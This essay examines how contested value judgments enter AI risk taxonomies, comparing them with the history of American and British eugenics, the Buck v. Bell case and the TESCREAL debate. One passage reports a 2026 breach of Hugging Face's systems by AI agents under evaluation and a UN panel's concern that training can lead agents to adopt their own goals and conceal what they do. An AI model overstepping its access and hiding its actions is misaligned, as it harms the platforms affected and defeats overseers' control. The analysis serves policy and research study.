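# Contested values in AI risk taxonomies: how to find them, and what the history of eugenics teaches

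## What risk taxonomies do, and why eugenics is a useful comparison

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence into categories and often ranks them by priority. Governments, companies and researchers use taxonomies to decide which harms to study, measure and regulate, and where to direct funding. Every taxonomy depends on judgments about what is bad and how bad it is, and those judgments are hard to see once they become headings in a table. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by influencing who has children, is a well-documented case of value judgments being hidden in this way. Its supporters presented contested judgments about human worth as findings of biology, and legislatures and courts acted on them.

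A British example shows on a small scale how a classification can decide an outcome. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new AI models. The UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) gives its remit as "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A week later, the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the same range and identified the most extreme risk as humanity losing control of AI completely.

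In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee that the institute would work on "the most serious risks", including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team inside the institute took on AI-assisted fraud, while other programmes in Kyle's department took on bias. Kyle's reasons were public expectations of such a body and a rise in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Neither reason involves a comparison of the damage done by biased models with the damage done by fraud, and the division of work depended mostly on which risks counted as security.

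People disagreed about whether anything had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fit priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, took the same position, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also explicitly addressed societal issues, such as AI's potential to manipulate public opinion. The critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The launch documents contradict "always", at least as a description of the remit, but they don't show how much staff time went to bias, and it may have been little.

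### Taxonomies, agendas and capture

Kyle's remit is a small risk taxonomy, with two classes (security risks and the rest) and a rule about which comes first. Published taxonomies have more categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Researchers at Google DeepMind sort risks into six groups and 21 subgroups, from toxic content to environmental damage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sorts them by cause, asking whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it was caused before or after deployment. A chatbot that insults a user falls under toxicity in DeepMind's scheme. In Yampolskiy's it would be an unintentional failure of an AI system after deployment, which helps an engineer know when to look but leaves out the insult.

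A taxonomy usually supports a research agenda, the set of questions that a field, funder or institution treats as worth working on. Both may depend on a contested value, a judgment about what is good, bad or important on which informed people reasonably disagree. One example is the judgment that a government testing laboratory should put security before fairness.

This sort of disagreement is different from capture, which means steering research or regulation towards the interests or outlook of a narrow group, intentionally or not. Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, describe familiar cases in which drug, tobacco, food and energy companies ran biased or misleading studies to protect their business. They add that researchers funded by environmental, political or consumer groups have sometimes distorted science too, for causes they thought worthy.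 A good cause therefore doesn't rule out capture, and an auditor has to be as ready to allege capture by critics of AI companies or by a safety charity as by the companies themselves.

### Four places where a value can enter

The definition of harm comes before everything else in a taxonomy. Technical writers use the word "risk" in at least five senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and the standard one in many disciplines is an expected value:

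risk = probability of the event × severity of the event

Analysts often measure severity by the number of people killed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 500 people then has a risk of half a death. But the arithmetic doesn't require deaths as the unit, and a different unit gives a different risk. Measured in deaths, a hiring model that rejects every applicant over fifty has a risk of zero if it causes no deaths.

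The next choice is which categories to include. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) acknowledges that military AI brings safety and security risks, but leaves it out of scope. A larger example comes from the series of international assessments that governments set up after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the series to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and sorted them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covered seven domains, including the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the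 first project and co-chairs the UN panel behind the second, so the difference can hardly be explained by one chair's opinion of what matters. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a division of labour. That is a sensible reason, but a legislator who reads only the narrower report will still see a list of AI risks that omits privacy.

Ranking AI risks brings in values even when everyone accepts the same categories. A ranking by recorded incidents puts fraud and misinformation near the top, while a ranking by the worst conceivable outcome puts an AI-assisted biological weapon there. Rao and colleagues show how much rankings can differ. They compared 2,863 risks that developers had described in their models' documentation, 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects researchers' taxonomies, and 869 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made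 up the largest share of the incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them little attention. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents.

The incident count has biases too, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging the researchers' interests. The database consists of media reports that contributors submit and volunteers edit, so it omits harms that journalists don't notice and harms that haven't happened yet. Someone who ranks by incidents assumes that the recorded past is the right guide, which is reasonable for fraud but much less so for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

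The standard of evidence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it looks like purely a matter of method. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis may be wrong, and philosophers call the chance of that error inductive risk. Scientists normally guard harder against false positives (announcing an effect that isn't there) than against missing a real effect. That preference ought to be reversed in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine but can't be sure. Grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay, while flying a faulty one may kill everyone aboard. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on a value judgment about how bad each mistake would be.

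*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies the aircraft reasoning to AI. It argues that because some harms from advanced systems would be irreversible, researchers should examine every claim that a system is safe as though it were false. American policy has leaned the other way. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a new name for the US AI Safety Institute and said it would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). A taxonomy limited to demonstrable risks leaves out any AI harm that nobody can yet demonstrate, however severe.

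Lutnick's own list does not fit the rule neatly. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is not the same as demonstrating it. Perhaps "demonstrable" meant only that laboratories can test for the capability. If it meant more, biosecurity is on the list because the possible harm is so severe, which is Navaie's kind of argument. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More data will ease the dilemma, but somebody still has to decide whether it is worse to act too early or to wait too long.

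### Containing, contesting and hiding values

Critics of a taxonomy often treat three claims as one: that it contains values, that people dispute those values, and that somebody hid or imposed them.

Every taxonomy contains values, so we can't fault a particular one just for containing them. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from medicine to apartheid, write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable and not inherently bad, though dangerous. Some philosophers would resist so general a claim. Resnik and Elliott name Haack, Betz and Hudson among those who still accept some version of the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should stay out of the scientific assessment of evidence. Holman and Wilholt, in *The new demarcation problem*, report a general consensus against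 this ideal among philosophers who work on the question, and want the debate to move on to which influences of values are legitimate.

The dispute over the value-free ideal matters less for taxonomies than it might seem. Defenders of the ideal accept that funding and ethical limits affect which research gets done, but they object to values in the weighing of evidence. A list of harms is drawn up before anyone weighs evidence, and "harm" already means something bad. The ideal therefore challenges a taxonomy mainly on its standard of evidence. Defenders could fairly ask scientists to report how strong the evidence is and let officials decide when it is strong enough to act on.

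A contested value isn't necessarily wrong either. The fault is in presenting it as settled, for instance by calling one harm "serious" and another not, without saying by what measure. Hidden values are easier to check for, by asking whether a reader of the taxonomy could tell that somebody had made a choice. Bengio and colleagues pass this test because they announce the narrower scope in a foreword and list the dropped subjects in a note. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* passes in part, since it discloses the exclusion of military AI but gives no reason beyond its "research focus". Kyle was open about where the new boundary lay, but the claim that the priorities had always been the same is weak because it presents a decision as if nothing had been decided.

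Imposition is a separate matter, since an authority can impose a value openly. Bowker and Star cite the American immigration service, which categorised some races and social classes as desirable residents and others as undesirable. The resulting quotas favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe over people from Africa and South America, especially the poor. The categories were not secret, but the people placed in them had no part in drawing them up and no practical way to change them.

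### Who disputes the values in AI taxonomies

Much of the argument is between two overlapping research communities. AI safety centres on severe harm from advanced AI, and AI ethics on harms to people from AI in use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers, about half from each side. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers dealt more with anticipated risks from growing capabilities. Both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The study used a language model to classify the papers, and 95.4% were classed as "disengagement". Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, and 59 tried to build common ground.

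The 95.4% figure is good evidence that the two literatures are developing separately, but much weaker evidence that researchers are avoiding each other. Although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, they give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field, including papers on narrow technical problems that may have had no reason to. This separation is still a problem for taxonomies, because each community can draw up a list of harms without hearing from the people most likely to object to it.

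Severe AI risk is no longer the concern of one research community. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks from their most capable models. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on Bengio and colleagues' assessment. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two readings of the breach. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Classifying the breach as a cybersecurity failure points to better security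 as the remedy, while classifying it as loss of control calls the training methods into question. Officials already take the danger seriously, so the open questions are how they classify it and who does the classifying.

### Why eugenics, and where the comparison breaks

Eugenics is a useful comparison because it was a respected science, and people who audit AI taxonomies don't expect to find a crank one. Francis Galton, a British scientist, named it in 1883, and prominent biologists, psychologists and university leaders took it up. The Carnegie Institution, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Harriman railway fortune funded it, and some of that money paid for the Eugenics Record Office in New York. American states wrote its categories into marriage and sterilisation laws, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Scientists and historians have since criticised eugenics at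 length, so it is possible to see that values entered it at the same four places as in AI risk taxonomies. Eugenicists counted poverty as a sign of bad heredity, made "feeble-minded" a category, ranked northern Europeans above southern and eastern ones, and accepted family pedigrees from their own field workers as evidence.

One large difference is that eugenics classified people as the hazard, while AI risk taxonomies classify systems, uses and outcomes. Anyone classed as "unfit" therefore became the target of the remedy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot dependably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or halt it. That definition does not treat any group of people as the danger, and the obvious remedies are to retrain the system, restrict it or switch it off.

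The difference is blurred in places, because some AI taxonomies have a class for malicious actors, and Lutnick's instructions also covered foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems". Such classes identify people by what they do or which state they serve, not by any supposed inborn worth, but an auditor should look there first for signs that a group of people is being treated as the hazard. AI taxonomies also determine whose injuries count as harms. No one considers an applicant rejected by a biased model a threat, but a taxonomy can still leave the rejection off its list of harms worth studying.

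## How eugenics gained scientific, philanthropic and official standing

American eugenics had its headquarters at Cold Spring Harbor, a village on Long Island where the biologist Charles Davenport came to run three institutions side by side. He took charge of a summer teaching laboratory there in 1898. In 1903 the trustees of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie had founded a year earlier, approved his plan for a Station for Experimental Evolution. The station opened in June 1904, according to *Eugenics Record Office Collection*, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's guide to the surviving papers. Its staff studied heredity by breeding plants and animals. The Eugenics Record Office followed in 1910, to study heredity in people.

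The station opened before the Eugenics Record Office, which helped eugenics gain scientific standing. The station's genetics was ordinary laboratory science, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Year Book No. 17* (1919) describes its work on sex in pigeons and water fleas, mutant fruit flies, and the cooking qualities of adzuki beans. The next chapter covers the Eugenics Record Office, whose publications included a study that classed a rural community, the "Hill Folk", as "hereditary defectives". Davenport directed both places, and an outsider could not easily tell that the evidence in the two chapters differed in quality.

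### Who paid for the Eugenics Record Office

Mary Harriman, the widow of the railway magnate Edward Henry Harriman, bought about eighty acres near the station in April 1910, and the office opened in a house on the land that October. The Carnegie Institution later printed a list of everything the office had received up to the end of 1917. The auditor of the Harriman estate supplied the figure for her contributions.

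| Donor | Purpose | Amount, October 1910 to December 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Harriman | Land, buildings and running costs | $246,832.82 |
| John D. Rockefeller | Field work | $21,650.00 |
| Lucy James | A field lecturer | $2,500.00 |
| Bleecker Van Wagenen | Publications | $1,737.32 |
| W. E. D. Stokes | Field work | $200.00 |
| Total | | $272,920.14 |

Harriman therefore paid about 90% and Rockefeller about 8%. Van Wagenen gave little, but he chaired a committee on sterilisation whose secretary, Harry Laughlin, was the office's superintendent.

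In December 1917 Harriman gave the whole establishment to the Carnegie Institution, along with $300,000 in securities to maintain it, and the institution took control on 1 January 1918. The securities and her earlier spending, which included the purchase of the land, total $546,832.82.

The DNA Learning Center, which publishes eugenics documents online, has a caption to The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* that puts Harriman's contributions at more than $500,000 over eight years, which agrees with the accounts. The office's own notes from 1939 disagree with the accounts. The DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)* puts the endowment alone at $500,000. But a later page, *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*, divides gross costs of a little over a million dollars into four roughly equal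 parts, one of them the endowment, which would make it about $250,000. That is much closer to $300,000 than to $500,000, so the writer probably mistook Harriman's total gifts for her endowment. *The science of eugenics and sex-life, love, marriage, maternity*, by Hadden, Robinson and Melendy, claims that she was spending "millions", which the accounts don't support.

The Carnegie Institution lent the office its name, but it is less clear how much of its own money it contributed. The 1939 notes suggest that the institution's net cost was very small after subtracting the endowment income, but they date from the month the office closed, when its staff had reason to make it look cheap. If securities worth $300,000 earned 5%, they would have brought in $15,000 a year. The budget was $25,000 at the time of the transfer, so the institution would have contributed perhaps $10,000 a year.

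The institution's name gave the office considerable standing. When the institution's executive committee accepted the gift, it opened its minutes with Darwin's *Origin of Species* and presented the office as part of the progress of biology since then. It praised Harriman's "philanthropic discernment" and called the office an "altruistic enterprise".

### What the money built

A board of scientific directors had given the office some standing of its own before the transfer. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell chaired it from December 1912. Its other members were William Welch, a pathologist at Johns Hopkins, the Yale economist Irving Fisher, the physician Lewellys Barker, the Harvard psychiatrist E. E. Southard and Davenport. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan joined a year later but went on to become one of the office's few critics among American geneticists.

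The New York Times reported that the aims the board adopted included finding out how to increase the country's "best strains" and studying the best ways of "restricting the strains that produce the defective and delinquent classes". The second aim took for granted that delinquency is inherited, which was the question most in need of research. Harriman had wanted the office to do research first and apply it later. In practice it did both at once, and Laughlin had drafted a law within four years.

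Most of the office's reach came from its field workers. Each summer Davenport and Laughlin taught a six-week course in human heredity, with lectures, practice in charting pedigrees, mental tests and visits to asylums. By 1918 they had trained 179 people. The total reached 258 by 1924, according to Arizona State University's *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*. Most had degrees in biology, and many were women, who had few other scientific careers open to them.

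The office placed 47 workers with hospitals, prisons and institutions for the "feeble-minded". It trained each worker and paid the salary for a year, while the host institution paid for board and travel and chose which inmates' families to investigate. The worker filed one copy of each report with the institution and another at Cold Spring Harbor. After the year, the institution was expected to take over the salary, and the Carnegie Institution reported that most did so and kept sending copies to the office.

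By January 1918 the staff of the Eugenics Record Office had started 534,625 index cards, each with room for forty entries, to locate people by surname, trait and place. They also held 51,851 pages of field reports. Families could add themselves to the files, and 2,618 had filled in a questionnaire on their own traits. People who wrote in for advice on whether to marry had to submit a family history first, which the staff added to the files. The archives were valued at $45,209.98 in the 1918 inventory, about a third of the value of everything the office owned.

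The office also had a monthly journal, *Eugenical News*, with a print run of 1,000 copies, and a 115-member professional society, the Eugenics Research Association, which was affiliated to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Laughlin, a former school superintendent with a strong interest in breeding racehorses, was the office's spokesman in Washington. He became the eugenics expert to the House of Representatives' committee on immigration, where he used the office's records to argue for restricting immigration. According to Arizona State University's account, later reviewers found that he had badly misrepresented what the records could support.

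### From a model law to Buck v. Bell

Laughlin published his model sterilisation law in 1914. It applied to people he counted as "socially inadequate" who were in institutions or living at public expense. By 1918 he and his colleagues had summarised the cases of 777 people sterilised under state laws, which they believed were nearly all such cases, and had compiled the resulting litigation from six states.

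Virginia's legislature based its Eugenical Sterilization Act of March 1924 on this model. Paul Lombardo explains in *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* that, besides their eugenic aims, legislators wanted to cut the cost to taxpayers of the state's rapidly growing institutions for the "insane" and "feebleminded". They also wanted to protect doctors who sterilised patients from malpractice suits.

Officials at the Virginia Colony for the Epileptic and the Feebleminded picked Carrie Buck, an unmarried seventeen-year-old with a baby, as the first person to sterilise under the act. A legal challenge in her name tested whether the act was constitutional. The colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, testified that her family belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class". Arthur Estabrook, who had worked for the Eugenics Record Office for years, travelled to Virginia, where he and a Red Cross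 nurse examined Buck's baby, Vivian, and reported that she was below average. Laughlin never met Buck but sent a deposition endorsing Priddy's view of her.

Almost all of this was wrong. Lombardo reports that a relative of her foster parents had raped Buck, that Vivian later made the honour roll, and that Buck's own lawyer had conspired with the colony's lawyer to make sure the courts upheld the law. So neither side's lawyer was trying to expose the weakness of the evidence.

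The case reached the US Supreme Court in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, which approvingly described the act's procedure: a petition to the institution's board, notice to the inmate and guardian, a hearing, and appeals to two levels of court. He gave the substance little scrutiny, writing that, given what the legislature had declared and the trial court had found, "we cannot say as matter of law that the grounds do not exist". He then compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and upheld the order. Justice Butler dissented without giving reasons.

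Holmes relied on a legislative declaration that heredity plays an important part in mental defect and a judicial finding that Buck would probably have defective children. Although these came from separate branches of government, both drew on the work of the same small office. Virginia's legislators had worked from Laughlin's text, and the trial judge had heard from Laughlin and Estabrook. By deferring to the legislature and the trial judge, the Court in effect deferred to that office too.

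Doctors went on to sterilise about 8,300 people in Virginia. Lombardo puts the national total at more than 60,000, in 33 states. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising repeat offenders because the law treated chicken thieves and embezzlers differently, but the Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. In Germany, the Nazi government borrowed from Laughlin's model law for its own 1933 sterilisation law, under which doctors sterilised more than 350,000 people.

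The office's influence is easily overstated. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, three years before the office existed, and twelve states had such laws by the time the model appeared. Arizona State University's statement that more than thirty states adopted the model is therefore hard to accept as it stands. If Lombardo's counts are right, only about 21 states can have based their first law on it, though some of the earlier twelve may have rewritten theirs to match. California accounted for 2,500 of the roughly 3,000 involuntary sterilisations before 1924.

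The office contributed a version of the law that survived in court. About 95% of the sterilisations came after 1924, and Lombardo dates wide public acceptance to the late 1920s. The ruling can't fully explain the increase, since other states also faced the costs that had moved Virginia's legislators. But after 1927, a state that had hesitated over whether such a law was constitutional knew that it was.

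### Why the same campaign failed in Britain

British eugenicists had many eminent supporters. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, was an honorary member of the Eugenics Education Society and the first president of the Genetical Society, the professional body that British geneticists founded in 1919. Reginald Punnett, who held the Cambridge chair of genetics named after Balfour, also belonged to both societies and succeeded him as president of the Genetical Society.

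Eugenics also received money in Britain, though apparently less than in the United States. Francis Galton gave the University of London £500 a year from 1904 for an office also called the Eugenics Record Office, according to the Wellcome Collection's *Papers Relating to the Establishment of the Eugenics Record Office*. That was about $2,400 at the exchange rate of the time, or a tenth of the later budget at Cold Spring Harbor. He also left the university money for eugenics in his will.

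William Bateson, the country's most important geneticist, had given genetics its name. He was sympathetic to the aims of eugenics but kept his distance from the movement. When the eugenics society invited him to lecture in 1921, he told his hosts that he had never felt able to join them. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to his concern for the independence of his science. He compared alliances between pure research and an applied cause to the mating of spiders, because he thought that research tied too closely to such a cause would be consumed by it.

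Bateson died in February 1926. A year later the Eugenics Society, as it was by then called, sent the members of the Genetical Society a circular asking them to join. Five people who belonged to both societies signed it, including the statistician Ronald Fisher and the biologist Julian Huxley. The Eugenics Society was drafting a bill to legalise sterilisation and wanted geneticists to vouch for it. Four people joined in response, including Edith Rebecca Saunders, who had founded the Genetical Society with Bateson.

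Fisher's main service to the campaign was a number. In 1917 Punnett had calculated how long it would take to reduce "mental defect" by sterilising everyone who showed it. He assumed that the cause was a single recessive gene, so that only people who inherited it from both parents were affected. If *q* is the proportion of gene copies that are defective and people mate at random, a fraction *q*² of them are affected. Preventing all of those from having children changes the proportion in the next generation to:

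*q*₁ = *q* / (1 + *q*)

If one person in 100 is affected, *q* is 0.1. After one generation, *q* falls to about 0.091 and the affected fraction falls from 1% to about 0.83%. This is the 17.4% reduction that Fisher published in 1924. By the same equation, it takes 22 generations to reach one affected person in 1,000. Punnett presented the result this way, which makes it look much less promising. Fisher also argued that Punnett's assumption of random mating made sterilisation look less effective than it would be, but the 17.4% follows from Punnett's own premises.

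*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces this number through the society's correspondence. The society's president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", preferably with a formula or two, to impress upon doctors that genetics was complicated. The doctors were unconvinced. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, observed that very few of his patients' parents were themselves certifiable. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold put the share at about one in twenty, which would limit the reduction to 5%. Punnett's assumptions implied that nearly one in five affected people should have had an affected parent, so either the genetic model was wrong or the authorities were missing most of the parents. By the end of 1930 the society had dropped the original figure from its main pamphlet.

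In July 1931 the Labour MP Major A. G. Church asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce the bill. It was far milder than Virginia's act, requiring the consent of the patient, of a relative or guardian, of the Board of Control and of a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. Church cited the support of 53 local councils, and The Woman's Leader's *Sterilization of Defectives* (1931) listed the Women's Co-operative Guild among the organisations in favour. But he told the House that he personally regarded the bill as a first step towards "the compulsory sterilisation of the unfit".

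Another Labour member, the physician Hyacinth Morgan, replied that mental deficiency only appeared to be rising because diagnosis had improved and standards were higher. He said that poverty and malnutrition were its underlying causes, and that a patient with the mind of a child could not give meaningful consent. He called the bill class legislation and pointed out that nobody proposed to sterilise Europe's royal families for carrying haemophilia. The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89.

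Contemporaries and historians explain the defeat differently. In *Sterilization, Mental Defectives Bill*, a women's paper blamed MPs' fear of religious groups in their constituencies. *Sterilization and the British Conservative party* (2015) faults the society's political strategy, including its reluctance to alienate Labour. Aylward and McGuire emphasise the doctors and the number that backfired. These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from a single vote how much each one mattered.

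Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with America. In Virginia the head of the institution wanted the power to sterilise, while in Britain experienced asylum doctors said it would achieve little. The American campaign could also try dozens of legislatures, so a defeat in Pennsylvania did not stop Indiana, whereas a defeat at Westminster ended the matter for the whole country. An unsigned medical editorial, *To the Rescue* (1915), listed ten states with sterilisation laws and three more where such laws had been vetoed: Pennsylvania, Nebraska and Oregon.

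The Nordic countries complicate this, because each had a single national parliament and all of them passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1937. *Race biology* (Saura, 2020) describes how Norway did so over the objections of leading geneticists. Kristine Bonnevie and Otto Lous Mohr attacked the country's main eugenicist, Jon Alfred Mjøen, as scientifically unsound and kept him out of their genetics society. Parliament still passed a law almost unanimously in 1934, building on Mjøen's groundwork. In Denmark, a social democratic minister promoted eugenics as part of the welfare state at about the time Morgan was attacking it in London as an assault on the working class.

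The campaign for sterilisation therefore failed in Britain despite its prestige and money, but succeeded in Norway without the backing of the leading geneticists. In every successful campaign, the government or legislature already saw a problem, usually the cost of institutions or welfare, that sterilisation seemed to solve.

### Five mechanisms and the evidence for them

Five mechanisms recur in the American case, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

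1. Borrowed prestige is well attested as a tactic and only weakly as a cause. *To the Rescue* recited the names of the board and in the same breath reported, as a finding, that 10% of Americans were defective and should not have children. Mallet's request for a difficult pamphlet is even plainer. But no record here shows a legislator changing his vote because of Bell or Welch, and British doctors were unmoved by Fisher.

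2. A funded problem is a question that a donor pays people to work on, with part of the answer already in the wording. The board's published aims are direct evidence of this, and the field studies of supposedly defective families match them closely. We can't know what Davenport would have studied without Harriman's money, though he was interested in human heredity before she paid for it.

3. The trained workforce has the best numbers behind it, and its members went on to jobs in hospitals, asylums and state institutions. The weak point is the claim that institutions generally kept them on after the first year, which rests on the office's own word.

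4. Owned data gave Laughlin something to cite that his opponents could not easily check. The evidence that he used it in Congress is strong. What the files contained seems to have mattered less than the fact of having them. When the staff compared 1,054 "subnormal" families with 701 from what they called better stock, the subnormal families had slightly fewer children, 4.4 against 4.6, and about twice the infant mortality. This hardly supports the fear that the unfit were outbreeding everyone else, yet the campaign carried on.

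5. A ready-made legal text is the mechanism with the clearest causal chain, at least in Virginia, where it runs from Laughlin's draft to the statute and the Supreme Court. The evidence is also good for Germany. It is poor for the claim that the model accounts for American sterilisation laws in general.

### What survived after 1945

Eugenics fell into disrepute well before its institutions closed. The office at Cold Spring Harbor became the Genetics Record Office in July 1939 and closed that December. In 1948, about 43,500 family folders and five tons of index cards from its files went to the Dight Institute of Human Genetics at the University of Minnesota, which kept them until it closed in 1991.

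Eugenics journals and organisations changed their names. In London the *Annals of Eugenics* became the *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and in the United States *Eugenics Quarterly* became *Social Biology* in 1969. The British Eugenics Society began moving into population research soon after its defeat in Parliament, as Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues note. By the early 1990s it was called the Galton Institute, and it continued to receive money left to the society. The Wellcome Collection's *Ricarde-Seaver Bequest* records a legacy that the society went to court to secure in 1934, and the institute took legal action again about sixty years later to keep the income.

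Some renamings accompanied a real change in views, and in other cases the views changed first. Gunnar Dahlberg took over Sweden's State Institute for Racial Biology in 1935, shifted its work from measuring races to studying human genetics, and wrote popular books against racial doctrine. The law changed more slowly. Sweden repealed its sterilisation act only in 1976 and Norway in 1977, and American institutions were still sterilising patients in the mid-1970s.

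Laughlin was the first president of the Pioneer Fund, an American foundation set up in 1937. One of its first projects was distributing *Erbkrank*, a Nazi propaganda film about hereditary illness, and it funded research on race and intelligence for decades after the war. Although its name never included the word "eugenics", the Fund stayed closer to Laughlin's programme than most of the organisations that had to remove the word from their names.

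## Deciding what a historical link to eugenics can prove

Names are a poor guide to what became of eugenics after 1945, so anyone who says that a present-day movement descends from it has to trace people and ideas. In an April 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, tried to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI system that could handle any intellectual task. Even if they are right about the history, an auditor still has to work out whether it discredits anything in a list of AI risks.

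### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres claim that the values behind much of the push for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The quotation is from their abstract, which appears on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
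| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for instance to live far longer |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, which grew up around the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An AI that can improve itself will soon be vastly more intelligent than people |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it |
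| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded this community |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres calls transhumanism "sort of the backbone" of the group. In Torres's account, Galton and other first-wave eugenicists relied on selective breeding, which takes many generations. A few of them, including Julian Huxley, asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human when a superior species might follow. When genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, it seemed that such changes might take only one generation. Gebru and Torres call the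 movement that grew from this hope second-wave eugenics, and they count modern transhumanism as part of it.

The last step goes from improving people to building better machines. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote what Gebru calls the first book on AGI, is the leading modern cosmist. Gebru reads him as wanting AGI in order to create beings that are no longer human.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres think the seven movements have a common ancestry, overlapping membership, a quasi-religious belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, and very rich supporters. Gebru and Torres also argue that the first wave's racism, ableism, class prejudice and preoccupation with IQ persist among members. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know about them.

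Gebru and Torres also discuss present harms. They argue that a company that wants its system to do everything cannot design tests of what the system should and shouldn't do, and that talk of saving humanity lets the company present itself as a safety organisation while its existing products do damage. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. Their point about testing is good, and it doesn't depend on any historical link to eugenics.

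Some critics of AI safety go further and reject the whole field of AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an analysis of the disputes between AI ethics and AI alignment, records their claim that all alignment concerns are rooted in eugenics, and their inference that this ideology deprives the field of moral and intellectual legitimacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) still draws on this claim, combining it with the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" these movements promise to liberate leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

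### What the documents show

Huxley is the best-documented link. He signed the Eugenics Society's appeal to geneticists in 1927, and his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" popularized the word. He was president of the society from 1959 to 1962, according to an online digest of the paper by Globaia, so the essay can't have marked his break with eugenics. In 1962 he was still asking what "conscious and purposeful efforts" might achieve, given what blind natural selection had produced. Krementsov's *Science of the Future* (2018), a chapter on the history of eugenics in Russia and Britain, opens with that passage.

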